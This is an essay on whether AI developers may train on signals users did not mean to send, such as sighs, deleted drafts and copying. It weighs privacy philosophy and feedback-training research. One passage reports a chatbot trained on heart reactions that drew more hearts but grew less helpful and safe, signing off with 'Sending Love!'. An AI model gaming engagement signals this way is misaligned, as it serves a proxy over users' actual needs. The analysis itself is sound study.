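# Consent and legitimacy when AI systems learn from signals people did not mean to send

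## Unintended signals and how AI systems learn from them

An unintended signal is anything a person's behaviour reveals to a system that the person did not mean to tell it. For example, people using an AI assistant rephrase requests, pause, delete half a sentence, or keep one suggestion and ignore another. A developer who stores these reactions can use them to train the next version of the assistant. Whether the developer may learn from such signals, and whether the person has to agree first, are questions of both privacy law and ethics. The answers depend a good deal on the signal and how it is used.

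In this example of five minutes of ordinary use, Ruth, who runs a small bakery, wants an email telling her flour supplier that she is ending the contract. Her microphone is on because she sometimes dictates. She types "I'm sick of these people", deletes it, and asks for a polite note. The assistant writes four paragraphs with two apologies. Ruth sighs, scrolls past the second half, waits eleven seconds, and types a request for a shorter version without the apologies. She copies three sentences from the new draft into her mail program, then closes the window. Her watch has recorded a small rise in her pulse.

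She asked the assistant to write a polite note, then to shorten it and drop the apologies. She never pressed a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. But she also showed it, or would have shown it given the right logs and sensors, that she was angry with her supplier, that the long draft annoyed her and she gave up on it about halfway, and that three sentences were good enough to send. She also paused before complaining, either because she hesitated or because she went to look at the oven.

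### Expressions given and expressions given off

In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished the expression a person *gives* from the expression he *gives off*. The first consists of words, or substitutes for words, that he uses openly and only to convey what everyone knows they mean. The second covers a much wider range of action, which others treat as a symptom of what he is like or how he feels, on the assumption that he acted for some reason other than to convey this.

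Goffman's best illustration comes from his fieldwork in Shetland. A crofter's wife would serve local dishes to a visitor from the mainland and listen politely while he praised them. She also watched how fast he lifted his fork and how eagerly he chewed, to check whether he meant the praise. Goffman calls this an asymmetry in communication because the visitor presumably attends only to what he says, while the hostess also attends to how he eats.

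Goffman also warns that the distinction between intended and unintended signals has "only an initial validity", since people also fake signals that seem unintended. Shetlanders liked to watch from inside a dark cottage as a neighbour put on a sociable face just before reaching the door. Some neighbours realised this and began putting on the face much further away. Goffman thought the observer would usually keep the advantage. Still, developers have an awkward incentive to keep users unaware of what is being recorded, because behaviour is informative when people aren't managing it, and a user who learns that her pauses count as ratings may start to pause deliberately.

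A company that logs people's behavior differs from the hostess in two ways. The visitor at the table knew that his hostess could see him, while Ruth may not know whether anything records a pause. The hostess could also do little with her conclusion except cook something else next time, whereas a developer can build such a conclusion into a model that millions of strangers use.

### Five classes of signal

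Ruth had more choice about sending some of these signals than others, which suggests a sorting into five classes.

- Messages meant for the assistant but not as feedback. Ruth's complaint about the apologies was an instruction, and a verdict on the long draft came along with it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, sort such messages by what the user does: repeat or rephrase the request, point out a fault with or without the correction, ask for clarification, or praise the answer.
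- Acts done for another purpose, such as copying, scrolling or keeping a suggested edit. Ruth copied three sentences because she needed them in an email.
- Abandoned text: words that a person types and then deletes, or never submits.
- Involuntary expression, which takes in sighs, hesitation, tone of voice and gaze. Someone sitting next to Ruth could have noticed all of these, and so can a machine: Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked readers' gaze through ordinary webcams.
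- Bodily and brain signals, such as pulse or the electrical activity of the brain. Reading them usually takes an instrument, and Ruth has next to no control over them.

A signal that a person can easily control can be more sensitive than one they can't. Ruth could easily have kept the sentence about her supplier to herself, but it would embarrass her far more than her pulse would.

These signals become feedback only when a developer interprets them as judgements. Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person means to give, such as a rating. Implicit feedback is a judgement that the developer infers from behaviour that had another purpose or none. *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of Google PAIR's design guide for AI products, makes a similar distinction, in which implicit feedback comes from product logs and explicit feedback from deliberate commentary. It also describes "dual" feedback, such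 as a public "like" that is visible to other people and also tunes a recommendation model.

The terminology is not settled. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, calls a user's tap on a heart under a chatbot's reply an implicit signal, though most people would see it as explicit approval. The label is partly justified, because users often tapped the heart more as a warm goodbye than as a rating of the reply.

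### Four things a developer can do with a signal

A developer can *record* a signal by keeping it in a log, or draw an *inference* from it about the person, such as that they are short-tempered. The developer can also make *in-session use* of the signal, by having the assistant react to it during the conversation without keeping anything for training, or *train* on it, which changes the model itself.

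Any of these can happen without some of the others. An engineer may keep logs only to trace crashes. The 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, as National Review quotes it, rated messages partly with "a classifier that measures user satisfaction", which is inference for research. Microsoft's design guideline *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs* lists evaluating a system and training it as separate purposes, even for ratings that users give deliberately.

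In-session use and training are the hardest pair to tell apart from the user's chair, because both can start from the same sentence. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the observation that a model can often repair its answer once it has seen the user's complaint. That is in-session use, and the user normally wants it. Their method then turns the repair into training. They show the model the original request together with the later complaint, and compare how probable each token (a word or piece of a word) of the original answer is with the complaint in view and without it:

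$$A_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ the user's follow-up, $y_i$ the token in question, $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it, and $\pi$ the probability the model assigns. If a user asked for a bare yes or no and then objects to an answer that added an explanation, the extra words become less probable once the model is given the objection, so $A_i$ is negative for them and the update makes them rarer in future. The method needs no ratings or paid annotators. The user types the same one-line complaint whether it affects only her own conversation or others too, and she can't tell which from her screen.

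Permission for one use of a signal does not settle the others. When Ruth agrees to logging, she cares about who can read the log and for how long. An inference about her may be false, or may touch on something she never raised. In-session use ends when she closes the window. Training changes a model that other people will use, and deleting her log afterwards does not reverse the change. Google PAIR advises designers to tell users that implicit feedback is collected and to get their permission up front, with an opt-out from things like behaviour logging. This advice is sound but incomplete, because a user who agrees to logging may not agree to training, and designers won't know unless they ask.

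There is also an engineering reason to separate using feedback within a conversation from training on it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues noticed that much of the feedback in real conversations applies only to the person giving it. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and later object that it should have been vegan. The assistant should follow that correction in the conversation, but training on it would teach the model to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. When the researchers had a model pick out the feedback that should apply to all future users with the same question, it selected 47.9%. A human annotator who reviewed 165 of these decisions agreed with 86.1% of them, so the exact share is uncertain, but about half of the feedback seems to have been suitable only for in-session use or personalization.

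### From a reaction to a changed model

Training on a reaction takes four steps. First, the system logs an *event*, such as Ruth copying some text. The developer then attaches a *label* that interprets the event, for instance by treating copying as approval. Next, the label is used to produce either a reward signal or a preference pair. Finally, in the *weight update*, the training program adjusts the weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the model that determine its output.

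A reward signal scores a model's output during training. Li (2024), in *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describes it as usually a single value assessing an action. Users don't react to most of the replies a model generates in training, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score. Han and colleagues built one from a million logged examples, labelling a reply 1 if a user had given it a heart and 0 otherwise. They then trained a chatbot to score well on predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety.

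A preference pair does without the number. It consists of two replies to the same request, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. In the method called direct preference optimization, the update reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma(s), \qquad s = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred reply, $y^-$ the rejected one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from before training, $\beta$ a constant that sets how strongly the preference counts, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words: make the preferred reply more probable than it used to be, relative to the rejected one.

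The numbers in this example are invented. A hundred people ask for a note like Ruth's and receive a long draft. Sixty like it, but most of those write their own note from it, and only 24 copy it. Another hundred receive a short draft; 50 like it and 40 copy it. The developer labels every copied reply 1 and every other reply 0. A reward model trained on these labels learns to score the long draft at about 0.24 and the short one at about 0.40, so when the two are paired, the short draft is preferred and the long one rejected. Before the update, the model being trained is identical to its frozen copy, so $s = 0$ and the loss is 0.693. Suppose the update makes the short draft 20% more probable and the long draft 10% less. With $\beta = 1$, $s = \log 1.2 - \log 0.9 \approx 0.288$, and the loss drops to 0.560. The training has worked by the developer's measure, but the model has become more likely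 to produce the draft that fewer people liked.

Whether a user copies a reply is an unreliable label for whether they liked it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as $Y = Y^* \times T$. The log records a copy ($Y = 1$) only if the user liked the reply ($Y^* = 1$) and was in a position to act on it ($T = 1$). A missing copy can therefore mean that the user disliked the reply, or that they liked it but had no reason to copy it. People copy a good factual answer into a document but hardly ever copy friendly conversation, however much they enjoy it.

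The proposed remedy is to estimate the two factors separately and correct for the habit of copying. The proof that this removes the bias holds only if the estimated probabilities match the true ones. The tests used datasets with known ratings and simulated who would have reacted, so it is less clear how well the correction would work on real copy logs.

Complaints are easier to interpret than silence, and *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses them to build preference pairs. The rejected reply in each pair is the one the user complained about, and the preferred reply is a new one generated by the model in training. The complaint is evidence against the first reply, but the user never sees the new one, so the method assumes that it is better.

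### Why developers want these signals

Developers learn from unintended signals mainly because deliberate feedback is scarce. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages at Meta received a heart. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that asking people for more ratings can disrupt the conversation. People also react without being asked. An automatic labeller found dissatisfaction in about 12% of the 88,920 ChatGPT conversations that Wang, Li and colleagues used, and satisfaction in about 5%. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes adjusting all the weights of a commercial coding model based on "implied user feedback".

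Researchers disagree about how useful these signals are. Liu and colleagues got mixed results, with gains on short questions but none on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the evaluation method. They had models revise faulty answers with and without seeing the user's feedback. On real conversations, a larger model fixed the fault in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, while a small model fixed it in 53% with the feedback and 26% without it. But when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault, an AI judge comparing the two revisions picked it just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the small one.

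I would trust the direction of these results more than their size, because on the real conversations the automatic check for whether a fault was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators. The results also come from a model revising its answers with the feedback in view, which is closer to in-session use than to training. Kleine Buening and colleagues provide better evidence on training. They trained four small models on 14,000 logged conversations. Qwen3-8B, one of the four, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on a standard test of answer quality. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on that test, from 37.9 to 46.1, but did slightly worse on hard mathematics and coding problems.

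Training on these signals can also make a model worse. The version of Meta's chatbot that Han and colleagues trained most heavily on predicted hearts received 28% more hearts from real users but scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Taking this training too far produced a model that kept signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which makes sense if people tap hearts when they say goodbye.

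### Consent and legitimacy

Informed consent is permission that someone able to give it gives knowingly, freely and on purpose, though theories differ over how much the person has to understand. Legitimacy is broader: a practice is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it. Consent is one possible ground for legitimacy, but either can exist without the other. Suppose Ruth reads the whole policy and willingly agrees to let the developer train on her sessions, including deleted text. She has given informed consent, but the supplier she insulted in a sentence she never sent has agreed to nothing, and neither have the people who will use a model that has learned to seek heart reactions. Conversely, a dictation feature might wait a little longer when Ruth hesitates and keep no record of doing so. She hasn't consented to this, but it is hard to think of anyone with a reason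 to object. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of the feedback features in chatbot interfaces, treats the matter as institutional and calls for lasting social and technical structures through which the people affected by language models can raise their concerns. A consent box covers only each user's own data and gives her no say in what the developer trains the model to do with everyone's.

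## Whether accidental disclosure gives up a right to privacy

Nobody asked Ruth whether a machine could learn from her sigh. A developer might say that nobody had to, because she sighed within range of a microphone she had switched on herself. The developer would be assuming that people can lose a right to privacy by revealing something accidentally. Philosophers have disagreed about this since the 1970s, mostly using hypothetical cases.

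Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, imagine a famous actress, Annabel, who has a rare, hard-to-diagnose genetic disorder and wants nobody to know. To promote genetic research, she posts her DNA online under her own name, unaware that a specialist could find the disorder in it. Brian, a specialist, finds it and tells the newspapers. In another version, she tells Sherlock Holmes a few stories at a party, and he deduces from them that she has the disorder.

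Brian seems to be the one who did wrong, since he published her secret, while Holmes only listened and thought. A system that infers a user's mood from sighs is closer to Holmes, at least until somebody acts on the result.

### Letting something slip

The view that Annabel has no complaint against either man goes back to Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Right to Privacy* (1975). Thomson doubted that privacy was a separate right. According to course notes from Pomona College, she hypothesized that it consists of parts of other rights, chiefly those over property and over one's own person. The owner of a watch, for example, has a right that others not look at it. She waives that right when she wears the watch in public, but keeps it while the watch is in her house.

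Thomson also considered the owner of a picture, who might invite people to look at it, make them look, or not mind if they do. The owner might instead want nobody to see it but leave it where visitors could hardly avoid seeing it, or where nobody could guess that it belonged to anyone. Thomson held that the owner waives the right in all these cases, unintentionally in the last two.

Thomson reasoned the same way about a couple who quarrel loudly beside an open window. A passer-by who stops to listen may be behaving badly but violates no right, because the couple took "none of the conventional and easily available steps" to avoid being overheard. If they quarrel quietly with the windows closed and a neighbour picks up the sound with an amplifier, he violates their right. On her view, whether picking up what leaks out violates a right depends partly on what people did to keep it in and what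 someone else had to do to get it.

Thomson did not discuss inference explicitly, but Rumbold and Wilson think her reasoning covers it. If leaving an old school photograph lying around waives the right over the photograph, it presumably also waives the right over what people can infer from it, such as how happy its owner was at school.

Rumbold and Wilson argue that nobody can waive a right to privacy by accident, because waiving a right is something one does on purpose. An accident can only make some of other people's duties impossible to fulfil, or "defunct". If the neighbours shout loudly enough, you can't help hearing that they are having an argument, but you still have a duty not to follow the details or repeat them. Rumbold and Wilson likewise find it perfectly clear that one should not read an intimate email that lands in the wrong inbox, though commentators tend to call this case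 unclear.

Part of this dispute is about the word "waiver". Hanin (2022), in *Privacy Rights Forfeiture*, points out that Thomson often used it when she meant forfeiture. People waive a right on purpose, but they forfeit one through their conduct, usually without wanting to. A parent who abuses a child, for example, can forfeit parental rights without agreeing to give them up. If Thomson's verdict on the open window is about forfeiture, it avoids the objection that nobody waives a right by accident. But defending it then requires explaining why people should lose their right to privacy through carelessness.

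Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, offers another answer to Rumbold and Wilson. On some theories, consent is an act of communication, and people can communicate something they did not intend, so someone who nods at the wrong moment may have agreed. This is plausible for nods, which have a settled meaning. It gives a developer little justification for using a sigh, because people do not take a sigh to mean "you may record this".

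### Conclusions that a person never meant to share

Rumbold and Wilson's argument about inference takes four steps:

1. A person who has a right to privacy over a fact keeps it until she waives it, and she can only waive it on purpose.
2. By publishing one fact on purpose, she waives the right over that fact.
3. Other people may be able to work out a second fact from the first without her knowing that they can.
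4. Since she never meant to publish the second fact, she has not waived the right over it.

The resulting duties fall on whoever infers the private information. Brian should not have gone to the newspapers, and Holmes infringes Annabel's right as soon as he tries to deduce her condition, even if he tells no one.

Rumbold and Wilson accept this odd result but limit it. A guest who tastes a friend's coq au vin and knows at once that the friend did not spend the summer training as a chef does not infringe the friend's privacy, because the guest could not have avoided the conclusion. Judgements of character are also exempt, since whether someone is wise or modest is for others to decide. An infringement can be justified, as when someone tells the family that a sister has lost her job so that they can support her. People need to hold back only when they have reason to think the person would want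 the fact kept private, so Brian may announce the colour of Annabel's eyes.

Rumbold and Wilson apply this to Samaritans Radar, an app that a British and Irish suicide-prevention charity launched in 2014. It scanned the public tweets of people its users followed and sent an alert when someone seemed to be struggling. The charity did not tell the people it monitored, and said that privacy was "not an issue" because the tweets were public. After a petition against the app, the charity withdrew it for good nine days after the launch. Rumbold and Wilson think that detecting suicidal thoughts in this way violates privacy, while detecting flu from tweets probably doesn't, because few people mind others knowing that they have flu.

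Mainz defends the opposite view. His Inference Principle holds that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his main example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis at home. Smith doesn't realise that this reveals the state of his kidneys, which he would rather Tom didn't know about. Tom learned about the dialysis from Smith and the medical rule from a textbook, so Mainz thinks he may put them together. In another example, Jones tells his neighbour Tim, a data scientist, about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data, discovers that owners of such trucks tend to vote Republican, and uses the model to predict Jones's vote. Mainz also applies the principle to people who disclosed nothing themselves but whose friends did.

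One argument for the principle is that if every earlier step toward a conclusion was legitimate, it is hard to see how the last one could not be. Mainz compares this to Robert Nozick's theory that a distribution of property is just if it came about from a just starting point by just steps. He also appeals to the common view that merely having a thought can't violate anyone's rights. Finally, he objects that Rumbold and Wilson's view would ask too much of Tim. If Tim knows that he won't be able to help drawing the conclusion once he learns what Jones drives, he would have some obligation to look away when the truck pulls in and to put his fingers in his ears when Jones starts talking about it.

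This is a good objection to rules about what people may think. It has much less force against rules for companies, because somebody has to build a classifier, train it and leave it running before a company can detect that a user sounded disappointed. Mainz points out that a computer already makes the inference in the truck example, so his argument doesn't depend on freedom of thought. But then his conclusion rests entirely on the argument from legitimate steps, which doesn't quite support it. Rumbold and Wilson mention a neighbour who has a key to your garden so that he can water the flowers. He may take the key and open the gate, but he may not swim in your pool. Mainz could answer that the swim is itself an illegitimate step. The two sides disagree about whether drawing an unwelcome conclusion is more like swimming in the pool or noticing that there is one.

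Most writers on privacy discuss direct ways of finding things out, such as X-raying someone's safe. In *Don't Look*, Munch (2021) argues that privacy rights can also restrict statistical inference, which has the form "most Fs are Gs, *a* is an F, so *a* is probably a G", because some of the usual reasons for having these rights apply to both. One reason he defends is the fear that others will misuse what they learn. An employer who wants to avoid hiring sick people can use a reliable prediction of illness about as well as a stolen medical file.

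Mainz briefly suggests in reply that we object to the X-ray but not to the prediction because the prediction rests on information that someone obtained legitimately. That may well describe how people react, but it doesn't show why the difference should matter to the job applicant. Munch's comparison also has a limit, since it works only where the prediction is about as reliable as a look. A separate question is whether the law should regulate such predictions, for instance through the right to reasonable inferences that Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt have proposed.

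### The price of carelessness

Hanin agrees with Rumbold and Wilson that giving up a right over some facts does not give it up over everything that others can infer from them, especially if the inference is sensitive and hard to predict. But he thinks people can lose privacy rights through carelessness. Someone *negligently* forfeits such a right if three conditions hold:

- She should have been aware of a somewhat substantial risk that others would learn something she wishes, or on reflection would have wished, to keep private.
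- She failed to take reasonable precautions.
- Because of that failure, it would unduly burden others to have to act as if she still had the right.

*Reckless* forfeiture differs only in the first condition: she knew of the risk and disregarded it.

Without the third condition, forfeiture would be a punishment for being careless with one's own interests, which people are generally free to be. Hanin is concerned with fairness to everyone else. If a couple shout at an open window, passers-by have to work out whether the couple mind being overheard, may guess wrong and owe them an apology, and have to avoid listening in the meantime. Hanin thinks this is too much to ask when the couple could have closed the window. Anyone who overhears them owes them nothing, though we may still think less of someone who stops to listen.

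Whether a person was careless enough to forfeit her right to privacy depends partly on how predictable the risk was, how much trouble and expense the precautions involved, and whether she had a reasonable way to do the same thing in private. If the information is highly sensitive, that counts somewhat against forfeiture, but only if she was no more than moderately negligent. Someone whose only electricity supplier sells detailed records of her usage does not forfeit any of her right by signing up, however well she understands the risk.

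On this account, Annabel forfeits her right when she posts her DNA, because she knows about her disorder and should have seen that genetic data might reveal it. Had she added a note claiming privacy over any disorder in the data, she might have kept the right, since readers would know what she wanted and could easily comply. Hanin does not discuss the party, but under his conditions she keeps her right there. Nobody should expect a few stories to reveal a condition that doctors struggle to diagnose, so she has not been negligent. Hanin also thinks a duty to refrain from private thoughts goes too far, so presumably Holmes may think she has the condition but may not tell others.

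Rumbold and Wilson argue against forfeiture in general by pointing out that people who leave their keys in the car still own the car. Hanin replies that property may be harder to forfeit than privacy, for two reasons. Respecting someone's property only restricts what others do, while respecting her privacy can require them to control what they listen to or look at. Ownership also has to be stable for society to function. He admits that neither reason is decisive. The first is weak when the listener is a program, which has no curiosity to suppress.

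### A sigh near the microphone

Ruth's sigh can count as forfeiture only if she would have wanted to keep her annoyance private. If she would not mind the assistant knowing she was annoyed, Hanin would call the sigh an implied waiver. The developer can find out which it is by asking her.

Suppose she does mind. She knows that the microphone is on, but that doesn't mean she should expect software to listen between dictations, pick out her breath and treat it as a judgment of a draft. Hanin notes that one can describe a risk in more or less general terms, and the choice matters a lot here. She can predict that a live microphone may pick up noises. She is much less able to predict that a sigh will help train the next model, unless the developer has said so plainly. She could take the precaution of muting the microphone with a click, but we can hardly expect her to hold in a sigh that is out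 before she notices it.

The third condition is the hardest for the developer to meet, because ignoring the sigh would be little burden. Hanin allows that uncertainty about what someone wants can be enough of a burden. That makes sense for a passer-by, who can't easily knock and ask a quarrelling couple whether they mind, but a developer can ask users on the screen. The developer also set up the listening equipment, which makes it more like the neighbour with the amplifier.

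An ordinary sigh near a microphone is neither negligent nor reckless. Ruth could plausibly be reckless if a notice beside a mute button tells her that the system analyses and keeps her vocal reactions, and she reads it, minds this, and carries on anyway. If she can't do her work without the tool, the electricity example suggests that she keeps her right even then.

Thomson's test supports the same conclusion, since people have no conventional method of hiding a sigh at their own desk. T. M. Scanlon made a related point in his 1975 reply to her, quoted in Pomona College's *Scanlon on privacy*, that conventions mark out zones in which people can act "without the necessity of being continually alert for possible observers, listeners". Ruth would lose that kind of zone if she had to watch her breathing.

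Rumbold and Wilson would protect Ruth's sigh if the developer has reason to think that she would rather keep her annoyance to herself. But their exemption for judgements of character is awkward here. The right can cover the fact that she was annoyed on Tuesday morning, but anyone is free to judge that she is a bad-tempered person, even though that judgement could do her more harm.

Mainz's principle gives the developer limited help because it applies only to information that someone obtained legitimately. Tom and Tim obtained theirs legitimately because Smith and Jones chose to tell them, but Ruth chose to tell nobody anything. An involuntary sigh may lack this prior waiver, in which case the developer needs another reason why recording it was legitimate. Mainz deliberately leaves open what that reason would have to be. He does suggest that Tom might be deceiving Smith if he asked about the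 dialysis to learn something Smith didn't know he was revealing. A company that offers dictation and quietly collects sighs comes close to this. Mainz also assumes that the inference is correct, which it may not be if the sigh comes from tiredness or asthma.

### The deleted sentence

Ruth typed "I'm sick of these people" and then deleted it. Unlike the sigh, the sentence was intentional, but she also chose to take it back. Deleting is the closest thing a text box has to closing the window, because it is easy, free and what everybody does. A program that saves what she typed before she pressed send is like the amplifier. She keeps her right to privacy under both Thomson's test and Hanin's.

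A developer could object that people now know websites can record every keystroke. If so, deleting would no longer be much of a precaution, and Ruth might be negligent. But then companies could erode everyone's rights just by becoming notorious for intrusive logging. Hanin partially answers the objection with another case, in which a couple know that a trespasser is standing under their window. They do not forfeit their right by leaving the window open, because he should not have been there. The developer could therefore appeal to people's knowledge of the logging only if the logging were acceptable in the first place.

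Rumbold and Wilson reach the same conclusion by considering what Ruth wanted. They advise anyone in doubt to look for clues in the rest of a person's conduct, and a deletion is a fairly clear one. It isn't conclusive, since people also delete typos, but a sentence about a supplier is unlikely to be a typo. Mainz would let the assistant draw any conclusion from the sentence if Ruth had sent it. She didn't, so again there is no waiver for his principle to apply to.

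Munch and Mainz disagree about a case in which the developer discards the sentence Ruth deleted but keeps the timing of her keystrokes. Suppose a model predicts that she is angry with her supplier, based on a burst of typing, a run of backspaces and a rather cold email. If the prediction is about as reliable as reading the sentence, Munch's comparison implies that discarding the text does not answer her complaint. Mainz's principle implies that it does, provided that the developer obtained the timing data legitimately. Munch is more convincing here, because Ruth deleted the sentence to hide her anger, and it makes little difference to her how the developer found out about it.

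### Honest mistakes and unheard signals

The theories still disagree about who should bear the burden of an honest mistake. Rumbold and Wilson hold that people who take every care and still misjudge what someone wanted to hide have not violated that person's right to privacy. Their example is a villager in England who shares a photograph of a married Orthodox Jewish woman with her hair down, not knowing that she would mind. They concede that their view seems to disadvantage minorities, and ask people to bear minority norms in mind. Hanin thinks this is not enough, because careful people with incomplete information will still mostly guess what the majority would want. He would say that the villager blamelessly violated the woman's right and perhaps owes her an apology. Hanin's answer seems better when applied to developers, because a default setting that suits most users repeats the same mistake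 for all the others, and the developer is well placed to hear about it and correct it.

It is also unclear whether a system violates Ruth's right to privacy if nobody learns anything about her in particular. Rumbold and Wilson leave open whether an analysis violates anyone's right if it pools many people's data and makes no attempt to identify them, which is how a developer would probably describe training. Munch argues in *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy* that the American National Security Agency might have violated people's right to privacy without diminishing their privacy. On one account, people's privacy diminishes only when somebody gains access to a fact about them. A system that turns Ruth's sigh into a zero in a training set, and deletes the recording before anyone hears it, could likewise violate her right without diminishing her privacy. The story of Annabel doesn't help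 much here, because both Brian and Holmes find out her secret.

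## Deleted drafts and half-typed forms

In July 2012, Facebook counted how often people wrote something on its site and then didn't post it. *Self-Censorship on Facebook* (Das and Kramer, 2013) calls this "last-minute self-censorship". Sauvik Das was a doctoral student interning at Facebook that summer, and Adam Kramer was a company data scientist who also led its much-criticised experiment on emotional contagion. The study is a good test of whether a company may learn from abandoned text, because it avoided the most obvious objection by not keeping what people had written.

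### What Facebook counted

Das and Kramer followed a random sample of about five million English-speaking Facebook users in the United States and Britain for 17 days. They had enough information to include 3.9 million of them in the main analysis. Code in each user's browser monitored the boxes for new posts and comments. If someone typed at least five characters and did not share the text within ten minutes, it counted as withheld, even if the person posted it later. The browser sent Facebook's servers only a yes or no, not the keystrokes or the words.

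Over the 17 days, 71% of users withheld at least one post or comment; 51% withheld a post and 44% a comment. Users held back 33% of the posts they began and 13% of the comments. Das and Kramer had expected lower rates, and they suspect that their rough measure inflated the numbers. For instance, it would have counted someone who left the desk for 15 minutes while writing a status update as censoring herself.

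Das and Kramer explain much of the pattern by the imagined audience, meaning the people a writer pictures reading the post. Users withheld 34% of status updates, which almost anyone on their friend list might see, compared with 25% of posts on a particular friend's timeline. People whose friends belonged to many separate circles also withheld more posts. But users withheld 38% of their posts to groups, even though a group is a clear audience, perhaps because little of what people think of saying is relevant to a group. Those who used Facebook's tools for choosing an audience also withheld more than others, contrary to what Das and Kramer had predicted. These are all correlations, so they don't show what caused users to withhold posts.

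For *The post that wasn't* (2013), Sleeper, Balebako and colleagues had 18 Facebook users keep a diary of things they thought about posting but didn't. According to Das and Kramer's summary, some participants wanted to avoid an argument or were afraid of offending or boring people. Others felt that the post didn't fit the way they presented themselves, or gave up because posting was inconvenient, for example on a phone. Participants might have withheld up to 50% less if they could easily have chosen who would see each post. The diaries included thoughts that nobody typed, so the reasons for deleting a finished draft may be somewhat different.

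### How much a yes or no reveals

Facebook protected users by not collecting the text. Nobody there could read an insult that a user had decided not to post, and no hacker could steal it from the company's servers. But the researchers also recorded where each person had decided not to post, such as on their own timeline or a friend's, and compared the counts with users' age, sex and friendships. They also included political views for 322,270 Americans.

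Das and Kramer's records were anonymous, and they did not look at any particular user's activity. A company that kept the same records under people's names could learn a good deal from them. If a man started and abandoned six messages on his former wife's timeline in one week, the company could infer, without reading them, that she was probably on his mind. California would treat that inference as personal information in its own right.

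Discarding the words also doesn't stop a developer from training on the deletion. Training a reward model requires only a label, and "the user began to answer and gave up" can be recorded as a zero. If the developer of Ruth's assistant logged only that zero for her deleted sentence, nobody would find out that she was sick of her supplier, but her change of mind would still help shape the next model.

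### Deleting as a refusal

One argument against learning from abandoned text is that deleting a draft is a refusal to share it. A send button lets people write something and look at it before deciding whether to tell anyone. A person who deletes a draft has decided not to share those particular words, which is far more specific than agreeing to a privacy policy. A company that learns from the draft anyway overrides that decision. Rumbold and Wilson would treat the deletion as a clue that the person wants to keep something private, but on this argument the deletion is decisive even if the draft contained nothing sensitive.

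The argument is stronger if deleting is a way of communicating. Pressing the delete key tells the software to get rid of the text, and its meaning is about as settled as that of a nod, even though people who delete a draft usually don't think anyone is watching. Closing the window on a half-written message is less clear, because the person may have run out of time or lost the connection. Facebook's ten-minute rule did not separate people who deleted their words from people who left without deleting them.

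Someone who deletes a draft has chosen to tell nobody, whoever she was worried about. A company could argue that she only meant to keep it from other people. The people in Sleeper and colleagues' study did worry mainly about what their friends would think, and their reasons, as Das and Kramer summarise them, did not include hiding anything from Facebook. But that doesn't help the company's case much. People who share a post only with friends can expect Facebook to store it, because Facebook has to deliver it, whereas nothing about deleting a draft suggests that the company will receive it.

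The company's purpose also matters. According to The Independent, the engineers wanted to work out why people chose not to share so that they might persuade them to press "Post" next time, which would mean using people's refusals to reduce future refusals. Das and Kramer write that a social network "loses value from the lack of content generation", but they add that some posts, such as a politically charged comment, are better left unposted, and they warn against simply trying to reduce the number of withheld posts. A developer who turned that number into a reward signal would be ignoring this warning, because the model would learn to make people send more, including things they were wise to delete.

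In the study's defence, a bare count reveals little and can lead to a better product. Das and Kramer imagine a student who wants to promote an event for a special-interest group but doesn't, because he is afraid of spamming his other friends. Some of those friends might have liked to come. Better tools for choosing an audience would help him, and Facebook is more likely to build them if it notices that people are giving up. Similarly, if a third of a shop's customers abandon an order form at the box for their phone number, the shop can remove the box.

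This defence works well for totals, since the shop doesn't need to know who gave up and it is hard to see what a customer could object to. It works less well for counts attached to individuals, and it gives no reason to keep the words. The shop doesn't need the individual counts, and they can reveal things like the messages to the former wife.

### Forms that send text early

Many commercial websites have also passed on text that people typed but didn't submit. In *Leaky Forms*, Senol, Acar and colleagues (2022) used a crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, to test the 100,000 most popular sites in May and June 2021, once from Frankfurt and once from New York. The crawler typed an email address into the forms it found, and a password where there was a box for one, but never pressed "submit". The researchers then searched the outgoing traffic for what it had typed. They ignored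 anything sent only to the website itself or to a company that doesn't track people, since a site may just be checking whether a username is free.

Trackers received the email address from 1,844 websites when the crawler visited from Frankfurt and from 2,950 when it visited from New York, or about 3% and 5% of the sites where it could fill in an address. Some trackers received the address itself, and others received a hash, a string of characters computed from it. A hash hides the address, but the same address always produces the same hash, so companies can still use it to identify a person across websites. In the six weeks after the desktop crawls, 88 of the sites sent emails to addresses that nobody had submitted, mostly to offer a discount or invite the visitor back.

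Trackers also received passwords from 52 websites, apparently by accident. The cause was session replay software, which records a visitor's mouse movements, clicks and typing so that the site's owner can play back the visit. On 50 of the sites, the software came from the Russian company Yandex, which had tried to filter passwords out. Yandex fixed the fault after Senol and colleagues reported it.

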